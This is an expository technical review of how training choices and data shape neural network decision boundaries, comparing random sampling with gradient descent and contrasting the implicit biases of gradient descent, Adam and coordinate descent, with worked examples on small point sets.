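When Peleg and Hein widened LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters, trained networks became more accurate, while the accuracy of randomly drawn ones changed little. The probability that a random draw fits the training images also stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent, which found larger margins in wider networks. With more layers, randomly drawn networks became consistently less accurate, and trained ones either stayed the same or got worse. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, though only for small training sets.

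Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks improve with width, but Peleg and Hein scaled the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues divided the score by the product of the layers' weight sizes, which overestimates how steeply the score can change by an amount that depends on width. Peleg and Hein divided it by the steepest slope they measured at any training or test image. At a fixed loss, the accuracy of guessed networks rises with width under the older scaling and falls under the newer one. The average over all guessed networks is the safer figure because it requires no scaling.

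In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about depth. They analyse matrix factorisation, in which the learner multiplies weight matrices to reproduce a target matrix from partial information. They prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent is better in this setting. They also prove that guess-and-check generalises better as depth, the number of matrices, increases.

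A two-by-two table with one missing entry shows why this is plausible. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, so the missing entry is 6 if the rows are multiples of each other. The table can be drawn as a product of two random matrices, with k columns in the left one and k rows in the right one. For k = 1, the rows are always multiples of each other, so any draw that fits the three known entries gives 6. For large k, each entry is a sum of many random products and the four entries become almost independent, so the known entries give almost no information about the missing one. Multiplying many random two-by-two matrices has the opposite effect, because the rows of the product get closer to being multiples of each other with each multiplication.

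Depth helps in the theorem because it favours the kind of table the learner has to complete. It doesn't necessarily favour the boundary between two digits, so the theorem and the LeNet experiments are compatible.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, bound the error of ReLU networks drawn at random, without using an optimiser. They draw weights uniformly from all settings that fit n training points in a network of width W and depth D. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can reproduce the target, the error on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof constructs a large set of big networks that behave almost like the small one. Once n is large enough, these networks take up more volume in weight space than those that fit the points but generalise badly.

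The bound grows with width, which is consistent with the result for wide matrices. For a target network of width 2 and depth 1 inside a network of width 100 and depth 2, the bound is 400/n before constants and logarithms. That is too large to guarantee anything for a handful of points, and for larger n it doesn't rule out gradient descent doing better.

### Counting networks by training and test accuracy

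Pakman and colleagues used up to 600 training images in ten classes, far too many for guess-and-check. Their networks were convolutional, and each weight was either +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so it had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Pakman and colleagues estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings that label A training images and Q test images correctly.

The method, Wang-Landau sampling, comes from statistical physics. It starts with equal estimates for all combinations of A and Q and walks through the weight settings, repeating these steps:

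1. Flip the signs of a few random weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, undo it.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and begin a new count of visits.

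The walk easily reaches combinations that contain many networks. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate and makes further visits less likely, so the visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers of networks. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel, each over part of the accuracy range, and let them exchange networks. They counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range of about 10 percentage points around the peak. Even so, each run with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

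The number of networks with no training errors falls steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so one drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. With 30 MNIST training images, the most common accuracy for the base network was 28.5 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent after gradient descent on all the images at once. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent.

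The table gives the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for gradient descent on the whole training set at once and the second is for small batches. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes in the same format as the digits.

| Images and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
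| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are few and that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. The advantage fell sharply from 30 to 300 images in every case. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in five of six cases when training used the whole set at once, but in only three when training used small batches. In many cases, results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

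The conclusion also depends on whether we compare the two methods' error rates by their difference or their ratio. As both methods improve, the difference in percentage points has less room to be large. The ratio doesn't have this limit. With the base network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as whole-set gradient descent after 30 MNIST images and 2.2 times as many after 600. With more images, the ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. By this measure, only the Fashion-MNIST results support the idea that the optimiser matters less as training images are added.

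Pakman and colleagues caution that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks. The weight vector of a single neuron with binary weights and no bias term can point only at 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees. None of these fits all three of the example's training points, since the closest, 45 degrees, puts (1, −1) exactly on the boundary. Large networks have more freedom, but the experiment still used a variant of gradient descent designed for binary weights, and its advantage could differ from that of ordinary gradient descent.

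### Larger training sets and low losses

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues report that it estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. In many of its models, the most common networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned gradient descent. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

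Pakman and colleagues present their results as a bridge between those of Yang and colleagues and those of Peleg and Hein. Random sampling does much worse than gradient descent with a few dozen training images, somewhat worse with hundreds, and about as well with larger sets. This pattern is consistent with a bridge, but the studies differ in more than training-set size. Yang and colleagues selected networks with low loss, while Peleg and Hein accepted every network that made no training errors. In the single-neuron example, requiring low loss can move random draws towards the maximum-margin direction, so part of the agreement with gradient descent may come from the selection rule. Separating the two effects would require applying both rules to the same networks at each training-set size.

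### Which volume

Some of the disagreement about the volume hypothesis comes from different uses of the word "volume". Pakman and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that, among all weight settings without training errors, those that generalise well take up most of the space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the probability that random weights land in a region with a particular behaviour, such as a loss below some threshold. It found that earlier methods underestimated such volumes by millions of orders of magnitude, an error its own method reduces but does not remove. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measures how the volumes around trained solutions change with the size of the training set.

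These quantities differ for the two original training points. The neurons at 0 and 76 degrees label (1, −1) differently but lie in the same arc of zero-error directions, so they have the same volume if volume means the size of the zero-error region around a network. If it instead means the share of zero-error neurons that give (1, −1) a particular label, minus has about twice the volume of plus, so a result about the first quantity can't confirm or refute a claim about the second.

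Even when the share is known, whether most zero-error neurons generalise well depends on the target. Most of them give (1, −1) the same label as the second-coordinate rule, so they are right about that point if that rule is the true one and wrong if the first-coordinate rule is. Pakman and colleagues raise this problem in general terms. They argue that the volume hypothesis is better seen as a consequence of the architecture's preference for simple functions, which can be defined without reference to test data.

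### From accuracy to boundaries

These comparisons measure test accuracy, not the position of the boundary. Two networks with different accuracy must have different boundaries. In the test by Peleg and Hein, trained networks with suitable starting weights scored 96.3 per cent and guessed ones 82.8, so a trained and a guessed network must disagree on at least 13.5 per cent of the test images on average. But networks with similar accuracy can also have very different boundaries: two that score 83.6 and 82.8 per cent could disagree on anything from 0.8 to 33.6 per cent of the images, depending on how much their errors overlap.

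Networks that agree on the test set can also react differently to new training points. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares randomly sampled networks with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, on arithmetic with remainders. Both kinds generalised well, but after they memorised additional, noisy examples, the sampled networks still scored about 95 per cent on the original task and the trained ones only about 75. Their weights must therefore have differed in ways that the original accuracy didn't measure.

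Two studies come closer to comparing the boundaries themselves. Chiang and colleagues show two decision boundaries, one of which is produced by more than 10,000 times as much weight space as the other, but this comparison doesn't involve gradient descent. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied Wang-Landau sampling to a small fully connected network and a spiral-shaped data set. The most common zero-error networks had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. This study again measured accuracy, although the boundaries would be easy to plot for such data.

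For the three-point example, we can calculate part of the answer. A very wide random ReLU network that fits the two original points labels (1, −1) minus with 66 per cent probability. If it also fits the third point, (1, −1) with label plus, it labels (−1, 1) plus with 62 per cent probability. According to the early-alignment calculation, a ReLU network trained from very small weights should give these same two labels from almost every random start. The most likely random label therefore matches the trained one in each case, but more than a third of the random networks give the other label.

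No such calculation covers ordinary starting weights, but a small experiment could. The experiment could use a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons and no bias terms. This network's labels depend only on an input's direction, so testing 360 evenly spaced directions would locate the whole boundary to within a degree. Guess-and-check would need roughly 120,000 draws to find 10,000 such networks that fit the three points, which a laptop can handle. Gradient descent would then train another 10,000 networks from ordinary starting weights for comparison.

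For each direction, the experimenter would compare the share of guessed networks that label it plus with the share of trained networks that do. The experimenter would also compare how often each group gives both directions in a pair the same label, because different collections of boundaries can produce the same shares for single directions. Comparing two halves of the guessed networks would show how much difference to expect from chance. The experimenter would then repeat the whole experiment without the third point to see whether adding it moves the boundary in the same way in both groups.

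Trained networks should be compared first with all the randomly drawn networks, then with only those whose margins match the trained ones. If the boundaries differ in the first comparison but agree in the second, gradient descent affects the boundary mainly by making large margins more likely. If they still differ when the margins are equal, the path that training takes through weight space also affects the boundary.

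## Whether the boundary changes when only the optimiser, the starting weights or the seed change

Training a network involves choices other than the data, including the optimiser, the size of the starting weights and the seed. The optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to change the weights. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order in which training uses the data. Changing one of these choices at a time, while keeping the training points fixed, shows how much of the boundary depends on it.

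### Three optimisers on two points

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring length differently gives a different optimiser. If length is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent. If length is the largest change in any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, which is sign descent.

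Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, analysed this family for a single neuron without a bias term. They proved that, with small enough steps, each method approaches the largest margin in its own norm from any starting weights. This margin is the smallest correct-side score after scaling the weights to size 1 in that norm. If only one direction has the largest margin, the weights' direction converges to it. Their proof uses the exponential loss e^(−s), and they say it extends to the logistic loss.

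Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam also approaches the largest margin for weights scaled so that the largest absolute weight is 1. Their proof assumes that the step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and that no weight starts with a zero gradient. For suitable step sizes, the shortfall in margin after t steps shrinks like a negative power of t, much faster than the 1/ln t of gradient descent.

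The limit is again the smallest weight vector for which label times score is at least 1 at both training points, but which vector is smallest now depends on the norm. The point (1, 4) requires w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 1.

- For Adam, suppose neither weight exceeds m in size. Then w₁ + 4w₂ is at most 5m, so m must be at least 1/5, and only the vector (1/5, 1/5) reaches that minimum.
- For coordinate descent, suppose the absolute weights add up to m. Then w₁ + 4w₂ is at most 4m, so m must be at least 1/4, and only (0, 1/4) reaches that minimum.

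Both vectors also satisfy the condition from (−2, −6). Gradient descent therefore goes to 76 degrees, Adam to 45 and coordinate descent to 90, which is the second-coordinate rule. Gradient descent and coordinate descent label the input (1, −1) minus, while Adam's boundary passes through it.

The optimisers also react differently to a change of units. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every point by c, then convert the resulting boundary back to the original units. Gradient descent gives x₁ + 4c²x₂ = 0 and Adam gives x₁ + cx₂ = 0. Coordinate descent gives the second-coordinate rule when c is above 1/4 and the first-coordinate rule when c is below 1/4. All three give the larger feature more influence, but by different amounts.

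All this assumes a loss that never reaches zero. Gunasekar and colleagues found that, with squared error, the end point of steepest descent can depend even on the step size. For these two points, the step size can't change where it ends, because the targets +1 and −1 give two equations for two weights, and the only solution is (−1, 1/2), at 153 degrees. Squared error puts the boundary 77 degrees from where gradient descent on the logistic loss would put it, a bigger shift than either change of optimiser causes.

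### How a third point removes the disagreement

Adding (1, −1) with label plus brings all three optimisers to the same boundary. The two plus points together require w₁ ≥ 1, so every permitted vector has a size of at least 1 in all three norms. Only (1, 0) has size exactly 1 in each norm, because the two plus points allow only w₂ = 0 when w₁ = 1. Gradient descent, Adam and coordinate descent therefore all converge to 0 degrees.

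The range of zero-error directions is still 59 degrees wide. The two conditions meet in a corner at (1, 0), which is the permitted point closest to the origin under all three norms. No weights fit all three targets exactly any more, but the weights with the lowest squared error point to −4.5 degrees, close to the direction of (1, 0), and label every training point correctly.

AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, shows the same effect. It divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that these sums stay finite on separable data, so early gradients permanently affect the direction, and its limit depends on the starting weights and the step size. With the two original points, the second weight's gradient is always three to four times the first weight's. If the sums start at zero, the limit is therefore between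 45 and 53 degrees. If they start at the same large value for both weights, the limit is close to 76 degrees. With the third point added, the limit is 0 degrees in both cases.

The result depends on the new point's label. If (1, −1) is labelled minus, gradient descent and Adam both go to 135 degrees, but coordinate descent from zero weights changes only the second weight and stays at 90 degrees. The theorem allows this because every direction between 90 and 146 degrees has the same margin in coordinate descent's norm. So a single counterexample can make the optimisers agree, but only if the same corner is then best for all of them.

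### How long Adam keeps its own boundary

Zhang and colleagues left out the stability constant ε, a small number, usually 10⁻⁸, that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent, so its limit in the two-point example is 76 degrees, the same as for gradient descent.

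*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* calculates how long this takes. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the number of steps before the switch is proportional to the square of ln(1/ε). The classifier then still has nearly the largest margin in Adam's norm. After the switch, the number of steps needed to improve the Euclidean margin by a fixed amount grows like a power of 1/ε.

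In a rough check for the two points, the gradient drops to 10⁻⁸ when both weights are about 3.7. Turning from 45 to 60 degrees then takes about 35 million units of time, and reaching 70 degrees takes about 5 × 10³⁶, so for most practical purposes Adam ends at 45 degrees.

These results assume that every step uses all the training points. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, using one training point per step, converges to the same maximum-margin boundary as gradient descent. Changing how many points Adam processes at a time can therefore move the boundary as much as replacing Adam with gradient descent. In general, the kind of boundary that one-point-per-step Adam converges to depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, converges to the same kind of boundary at any batch size.

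### A straight boundary or a bent one

*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis of steepest descent to all homogeneous networks, including those with hidden neurons. In a homogeneous network, scaling all weights by a factor multiplies the score by a power of that factor. Late in training, each method again raises the margin in its own norm and approaches a stationary direction of that margin problem. But several directions can be stationary, as in the six-point example with its straight and bent boundaries. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues point out that in a version of their data with separable classes, a straight and a bent boundary are both stationary for gradient descent and for sign descent. They therefore followed the neurons from the start of training.

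Their data have two informative coordinates. In one experiment, up to a common scale, the minus inputs cluster around (−5, 0) and the plus inputs around (3, 4) and (3, −4), with a spread of 1.3 in each direction. The first coordinate alone separates most inputs, but the second helps because inputs far from the horizontal axis are usually plus. The best boundary has a corner near the origin and arms that run roughly through (−1, 2) and (−1, −2).

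The network has one layer of ReLU neurons without biases, and training changes only their incoming weights. The proofs assume unlimited data and a linear loss, which is minus the label times the score. Under this loss, a neuron's gradient doesn't shrink when the network classifies a point correctly, and each neuron trains independently of the others. The neurons therefore behave throughout training much as they do in early alignment.

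A neuron that points 10 degrees above the first axis and has a positive outgoing weight is active on almost all inputs in both plus clusters. The second coordinates of these inputs nearly cancel, so the push on the neuron points only 1.8 degrees above the axis, according to the formula that Vasudeva and colleagues derive. Gradient descent follows the push, so the neuron turns towards the axis. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each component of the push. Both signs are positive, so the small second component has as much effect as the large first one, and the neuron moves along (1, 1), at 45 degrees.

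Gradient descent turns even a neuron that points straight at the upper cluster, at 53 degrees. The neuron is still active on about 15 per cent of the lower cluster, so gradient descent pushes it towards 44 degrees. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, if the clusters are far enough apart, gradient flow turns every neuron with a positive outgoing weight to (1, 0) and every other neuron to (−1, 0), which makes the vertical axis the boundary.

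Under sign descent, neurons with a positive outgoing weight go to (1, 1) if they start above the first axis and to (1, −1) if they start below it. Neurons with a negative outgoing weight alternate between steps along (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so they move along (−1, 0) on average. In a very wide network, the score is then proportional to that of the bent network in the six-point example, whose boundary has arms through (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Each arm is 18 degrees from the vertical axis and 8 degrees from the best boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one for a range of cluster positions and spreads.

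In their simulation with these clusters, Adam produced a bent boundary and gradient descent a straight one, but Adam's accuracy was only 0.55 percentage points higher. Few inputs fall between the two boundaries, so the difference in shape has little effect on test accuracy, even though it is obvious in a plot. The pattern also held with 5,000 training points, 1,000 neurons and the logistic loss, where the gap in accuracy was 0.32 points. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 points than with the full training set.

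When each cluster shrinks to a single point, the contrast is weaker and both boundaries are bent, though to different degrees. Vasudeva and colleagues calculate every neuron's final direction, assuming starting weights so small that the first step determines it. At the cluster positions above, 70 per cent of the neurons with a positive outgoing weight end up pointing along (1, 0) under gradient descent, and the rest point towards the two plus points. Under sign descent, 41 per cent point along (1, 0) and the rest along (1, 1) or (1, −1).

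Even these shares depend on the step size. With infinitely small steps, a neuron that starts at 120 degrees turns gradually and stops at the upper plus point, instead of jumping past it in one step. The method used for the three-point example then puts only 20 per cent of these neurons at (1, 0). So gradient descent doesn't always give a straight boundary for three single points, and the result for wider data depends partly on the spread of the clusters.

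### Spurious features in images and text

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested whether Adam relies less on easy features in larger networks. In one task, training images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and those of 1 and 2 had a green one. They swapped the colours in the test images. A two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) classified 66.6 per cent of these images correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86 per cent correctly. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5 per cent of test images and the Adam network on 84 per cent, which is more direct evidence that the boundaries had different shapes.

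In pictures that stacked a digit on a photograph, the photograph always predicted the label and the digit predicted it 95 per cent of the time. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and digit that the network handled worst, was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam, so both networks still relied mostly on the digit. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0 and 84.7 per cent, so both networks had learned much more about the photographs than their original predictions showed.

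The next table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four standard data sets. The task in CelebA is to identify celebrities' hair colour, with gender as the misleading feature. In MultiNLI it is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the misleading feature. In CivilComments it is to identify toxic online comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the misleading feature.

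| Data set | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

The differences on the two image sets are well within the variation between runs. The differences on the two text sets are large, but on CivilComments SGD also had a much lower average accuracy, 73.0 against 83.7 per cent. SGD may have trained the language model less well there, which would lower its worst-group accuracy even if it does not particularly favour easy features. The researchers also tried only one step size for SGD on each text set and two for Adam. The digit experiments are therefore better evidence for a difference in the boundary than the text results.

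### Large and small starting weights

Neurons turn less during training when the starting weights are larger. The gradient of a two-layer network's score is proportional to the size of its weights. If all weights are ten times as large, each needs to move only a tenth as far to change the score by a given amount, and that movement is a hundredth as large relative to the weight. The neurons then hardly turn, and their kinks stay almost exactly where they were at the random start. Training only adjusts a weighted sum of nearly fixed features, which is called the lazy regime.

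In this regime, a very wide network behaves like a kernel method, which scores a new input by its similarity to the training points. For ReLU neurons without biases, if both layers contribute equally, the similarity between inputs x and x′ an angle θ apart is

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The trained score is a sum of such similarities, one for each training point, with coefficients that make every plus point score 1 and every minus point score −1. This assumes that the network's score starts at zero everywhere, which can be done by pairing each neuron with a copy whose outgoing weight has the opposite sign.

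For the three training points, the coefficients are 0.032 for (1, 4), 0.340 for (1, −1) and −0.045 for (−2, −6). They give the lazy network a boundary with arms at 151 and 263 degrees. When the network starts from very small weights, the arms are at 153 and 262 degrees, so the two networks classify only about 1 per cent of the plane differently. Both label (−4, 3) plus, unlike the single neuron. With only the two original points, the lazy network's arms are at 168 and 340 degrees, also within a few degrees of the boundary from small weights.

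The networks reach these boundaries in very different ways. With small starting weights, the neurons come to point in three directions, but with large starting weights they keep pointing in all directions and form no groups. Since the boundaries still end up so close together, a boundary alone does not reliably show how its network trained.

In other cases the starting scale determines whether there is a boundary at all. In Boursier and Flammarion's regression example, a network with small starting weights predicts roughly two thirds everywhere. If we count predictions above one half as plus, this network labels every input plus, including the middle training point, whose target is near 0. If the inputs are exactly −1, 0 and 1, the targets are exactly 1, 0 and 1, and a 1 is appended to each input for the bias, the kernel formula fits all three targets. It labels inputs between about −0.58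 and 0.58 minus and all others plus.

Larger networks can depend on the starting scale too. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, LeNet networks trained on 16 images had an average test accuracy 12.7 percentage points lower when their starting weights were large than when they were well scaled, because the large weights left a small margin. Networks from the two groups must therefore disagree on at least 12.7% of test images on average.

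### What the seed changes

The seed does not affect the direction that gradient descent eventually approaches for a single neuron, but in a two-layer network that starts from very small weights, it determines which group each neuron joins. In the three-point example, about 30 per cent of neurons with a positive outgoing weight turn to the direction (3, −1), and only these can give the new point (1, −1) a positive score.

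With five such neurons, about 17 per cent of seeds leave the (3, −1) group empty. The network then never labels (1, −1) correctly, however long it trains. This happens for 3 per cent of seeds with ten neurons, and for fewer than one in a thousand with twenty. Once every group has at least one neuron, the number in each no longer affects the limiting boundary, so the seed rarely changes that boundary in a wide network.

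Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, plotted the decision boundaries of image classifiers and compared them. The boundaries differed visibly between architectures, but repeated runs with the same architecture gave strongly similar boundaries, especially for wide networks. Very narrow networks also reproduced their boundaries well, and they report that networks at both extremes of width divided the inputs into relatively few regions. In the three-point calculation, by contrast, the seed affects narrow networks most. But that calculation concerns whether a handful of neurons can fit three points, whereas a narrow image classifier may be too small to fit its training set with any seed.

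Two networks with similar boundaries can still classify points near those boundaries differently. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) call such disagreements between runs on individual test points "churn" in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*. The starting weights, the order of the batches and parallel computation on graphics processors all contribute to churn. Because of the parallel computation, runs with the same seed can still give different results.

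*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures how much the boundary varies between repeated runs on the same training points, based on the region where the runs disagree. It separately measures the effect of training on only part of the data. On small training sets, the two measures could show whether adding a point moves the boundary further than changing the seed does.

### Comparing the effects

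In one experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues varied the optimiser, the scale of the starting weights and the seed on the same task. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1. Eight of them determined the label through a complicated rule, and a ninth matched the label about 90 per cent of the time. The network had three layers of at most 20 neurons and was trained on 10,000 points. The table gives test accuracy in per cent over five seeds, with SGD and Adam compared at similar training losses.

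| Starting weights, relative to He initialisation | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 98.1 ± 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 ± 1.4 | 97.8 ± 0.8 |
| 1 | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |

The effect of the optimiser depends on the scale of the starting weights. Changing that scale shifted SGD's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points but Adam's by less than half a point. Switching from SGD to Adam raised accuracy by 8.3 points at the ordinary scale but by only 1.7 at a tenth of it, which is little more than the variation between seeds. The optimiser had the largest effect here, mainly because SGD did badly from ordinary starting weights.

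Other training choices may have larger effects. Paiton, Schultheiss and Kümmerer (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far boundaries lie from inputs and how strongly they curve. The training method affected both much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. But the methods they compared include adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network. This changes the training examples too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. The result also doesn't contradict Somepalli and colleagues, because two boundaries can have the same curvature and distance from the inputs but run in different places.

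For a handful of training points, the ranking rests mainly on the worked example, because none of these studies varied all three choices on so few points and measured the boundary itself. With two points, changing the optimiser turns a single neuron's boundary by up to 45 degrees, while changing the starting scale moves a wide ReLU network's boundary by only a few degrees. With the third point added, the optimisers all give the single neuron the same boundary, but whether a narrow ReLU network fits all the points depends on its seed.

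## Which single examples move the boundary

The single neuron's limiting boundary doesn't depend on the seed, so if it moves when we remove a training point and retrain, removing the point caused the move. The three views differ on which points have this effect. If the late phase of training determines the boundary, the points nearest to it matter most. If the early phase does, points matter more when they are repeated or far from the origin. If volume does, the points that rule out the most zero-error weights matter most.

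### Three rankings of the same three points

The training points are again (1, 4) and (1, −1), labelled plus, and (−2, −6), labelled minus. With all three, the maximum-margin direction is 0 degrees. Removing (−2, −6) doesn't change the direction, because the two plus points alone give the solution (1, 0). Removing (1, 4) leaves the conditions 2w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that meets both is (7/8, −1/8), at −8 degrees. Removing (1, −1) returns the direction to 76 degrees.

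The first gradient step from zero weights follows the sum of label times input over the three points, which is (4, 9), at 66 degrees. Removing a point subtracts its term from this sum. To measure a point's effect by volume, we can find what share of the directions that fit the other two points it excludes.

| Point | Turn of the maximum-margin direction if removed | Turn of the first step if removed | Share of zero-error directions it excludes |
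|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −6) | 0° | 10° | 0% |
| (1, 4) | 8° | 7° | 7% |
| (1, −1) | 76° | 7° | 66% |

The point (−2, −6) has no effect on the limit or on the range of zero-error directions, yet it has the largest effect on the first step because it lies farthest from the origin. Ranking the points by their effect on the late phase or on the volume gives the same order here, but distance and repetition affect the two differently.

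Without (1, −1), the first step follows (3, 10), which gives that point a score of −7. Each copy of (1, −1) in the training set raises the score by 2. Three copies leave it at −1, so four are needed to classify the point correctly after the first step. Extra copies don't change the maximum-margin direction or the range of zero-error directions, because they only repeat an existing condition. They do change how quickly the neuron approaches its limiting direction. The second weight settles at 0.277 with one copy and at zero with four, so the remaining angle to that direction shrinks much sooner with four.

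Moving the point out to (10, −10) has the same effect on the first step as ten copies at (1, −1). Unlike the copies, it also changes the limiting angle to 33 degrees. A distant point therefore has more influence on the boundary early in training but constrains it less at the end.

In a two-layer ReLU network that starts from very small weights, all three points matter. Removing (1, −1) moves one arm of the boundary by about 80 degrees. Removing (−2, −6), which the single neuron ignores, eliminates the boundary altogether. The limiting score becomes φ((x₁ + 4x₂)/17) + φ((x₁ − x₂)/2), which is never negative, so no input gets the label minus. If we remove (1, 4) instead, the limiting score is

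φ((3x₁ − x₂)/4) − φ(−(x₁ + x₂)/8).

This is exactly zero for all inputs between 72 and 135 degrees, including (1, 4). Here, each training point supports its own group of neurons, while the single neuron has only one direction for all the training points.

### Three added points that keep the boundary straight

Lyu and colleagues prove that a point far from the boundary can help determine which boundary a network reaches. Their theorem applies to any training set that a straight boundary through the origin can separate. Let w* be the unit vector in the maximum-margin direction and w⊥ any unit vector at right angles to it. They add three points, all labelled plus:

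- H·w*, far out in the maximum-margin direction;
- ε·w* + K·w⊥, just on the plus side of the boundary and off to one side;
- ε·w* − K·w⊥, its mirror image on the other side.

The network has m leaky ReLU neurons in one hidden layer and no bias terms, and gradient flow trains it on the enlarged set. Each neuron's outgoing weight starts at the same size as its incoming weights, with a random sign. Suppose H and K are large enough, and ε and the starting weights are small enough. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), the score of the network, after scaling its weights to unit length, then approaches

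½φ(w*·x).

This score has a straight boundary that passes within ε of two added points, and its margin is smaller than the largest possible. The theorem also assumes that gradient flow follows a single path after the neurons align, which is not guaranteed because the leaky ReLU has kinks.

The direction w* has the largest margin among straight boundaries both before and after the points are added, so a single neuron would end with the same boundary either way. The theorem therefore does not imply that the added points rotate a straight line. They reduce the margin of the w* boundary to a very small value, and the network still converges to it even though a bent boundary would have a larger margin.

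We can apply the construction to the three training points, where w* is (1, 0) and w⊥ is (0, 1). Let the leaky ReLU halve negative numbers, and choose H = 200, K = 1 and ε = 0.1. The added points are (200, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The limiting boundary is the vertical axis, at a distance of 0.1 from the last two, and the network's margin is 0.05. A network with the score

φ(3x₁ + 2x₂) + φ(3x₁ − 2x₂)

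also fits all six points, with a margin of 0.10. Its boundary has a corner at the origin and arms through (−2, 9) and (−2, −9), and it stays 0.31 away from the two close points.

The point (200, 0) keeps training from reaching this better boundary. It dominates the sum that sets the early direction, so every neuron with a positive outgoing weight aligns 1.7 degrees from the first axis. A neuron in that direction already classifies all six points correctly. Without (200, 0), the same neurons would align at 69 degrees, where they misclassify (1, −1) and (0.1, −1), and the theorem would no longer apply.

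The far point also makes these neurons grow about twice as fast in the early phase as neurons with a negative outgoing weight. They pass plus points on at full strength, while the others point the opposite way and halve them. By the time these neurons have grown a thousandfold, the others have grown only about 34-fold. From small enough starting weights, the network then behaves like a single neuron, as in the earlier example with two lines of plus points. The probability in the theorem is the chance that at least one neuron starts with a positive outgoing weight, which is one half for one neuron and 99.9 per cent for ten.

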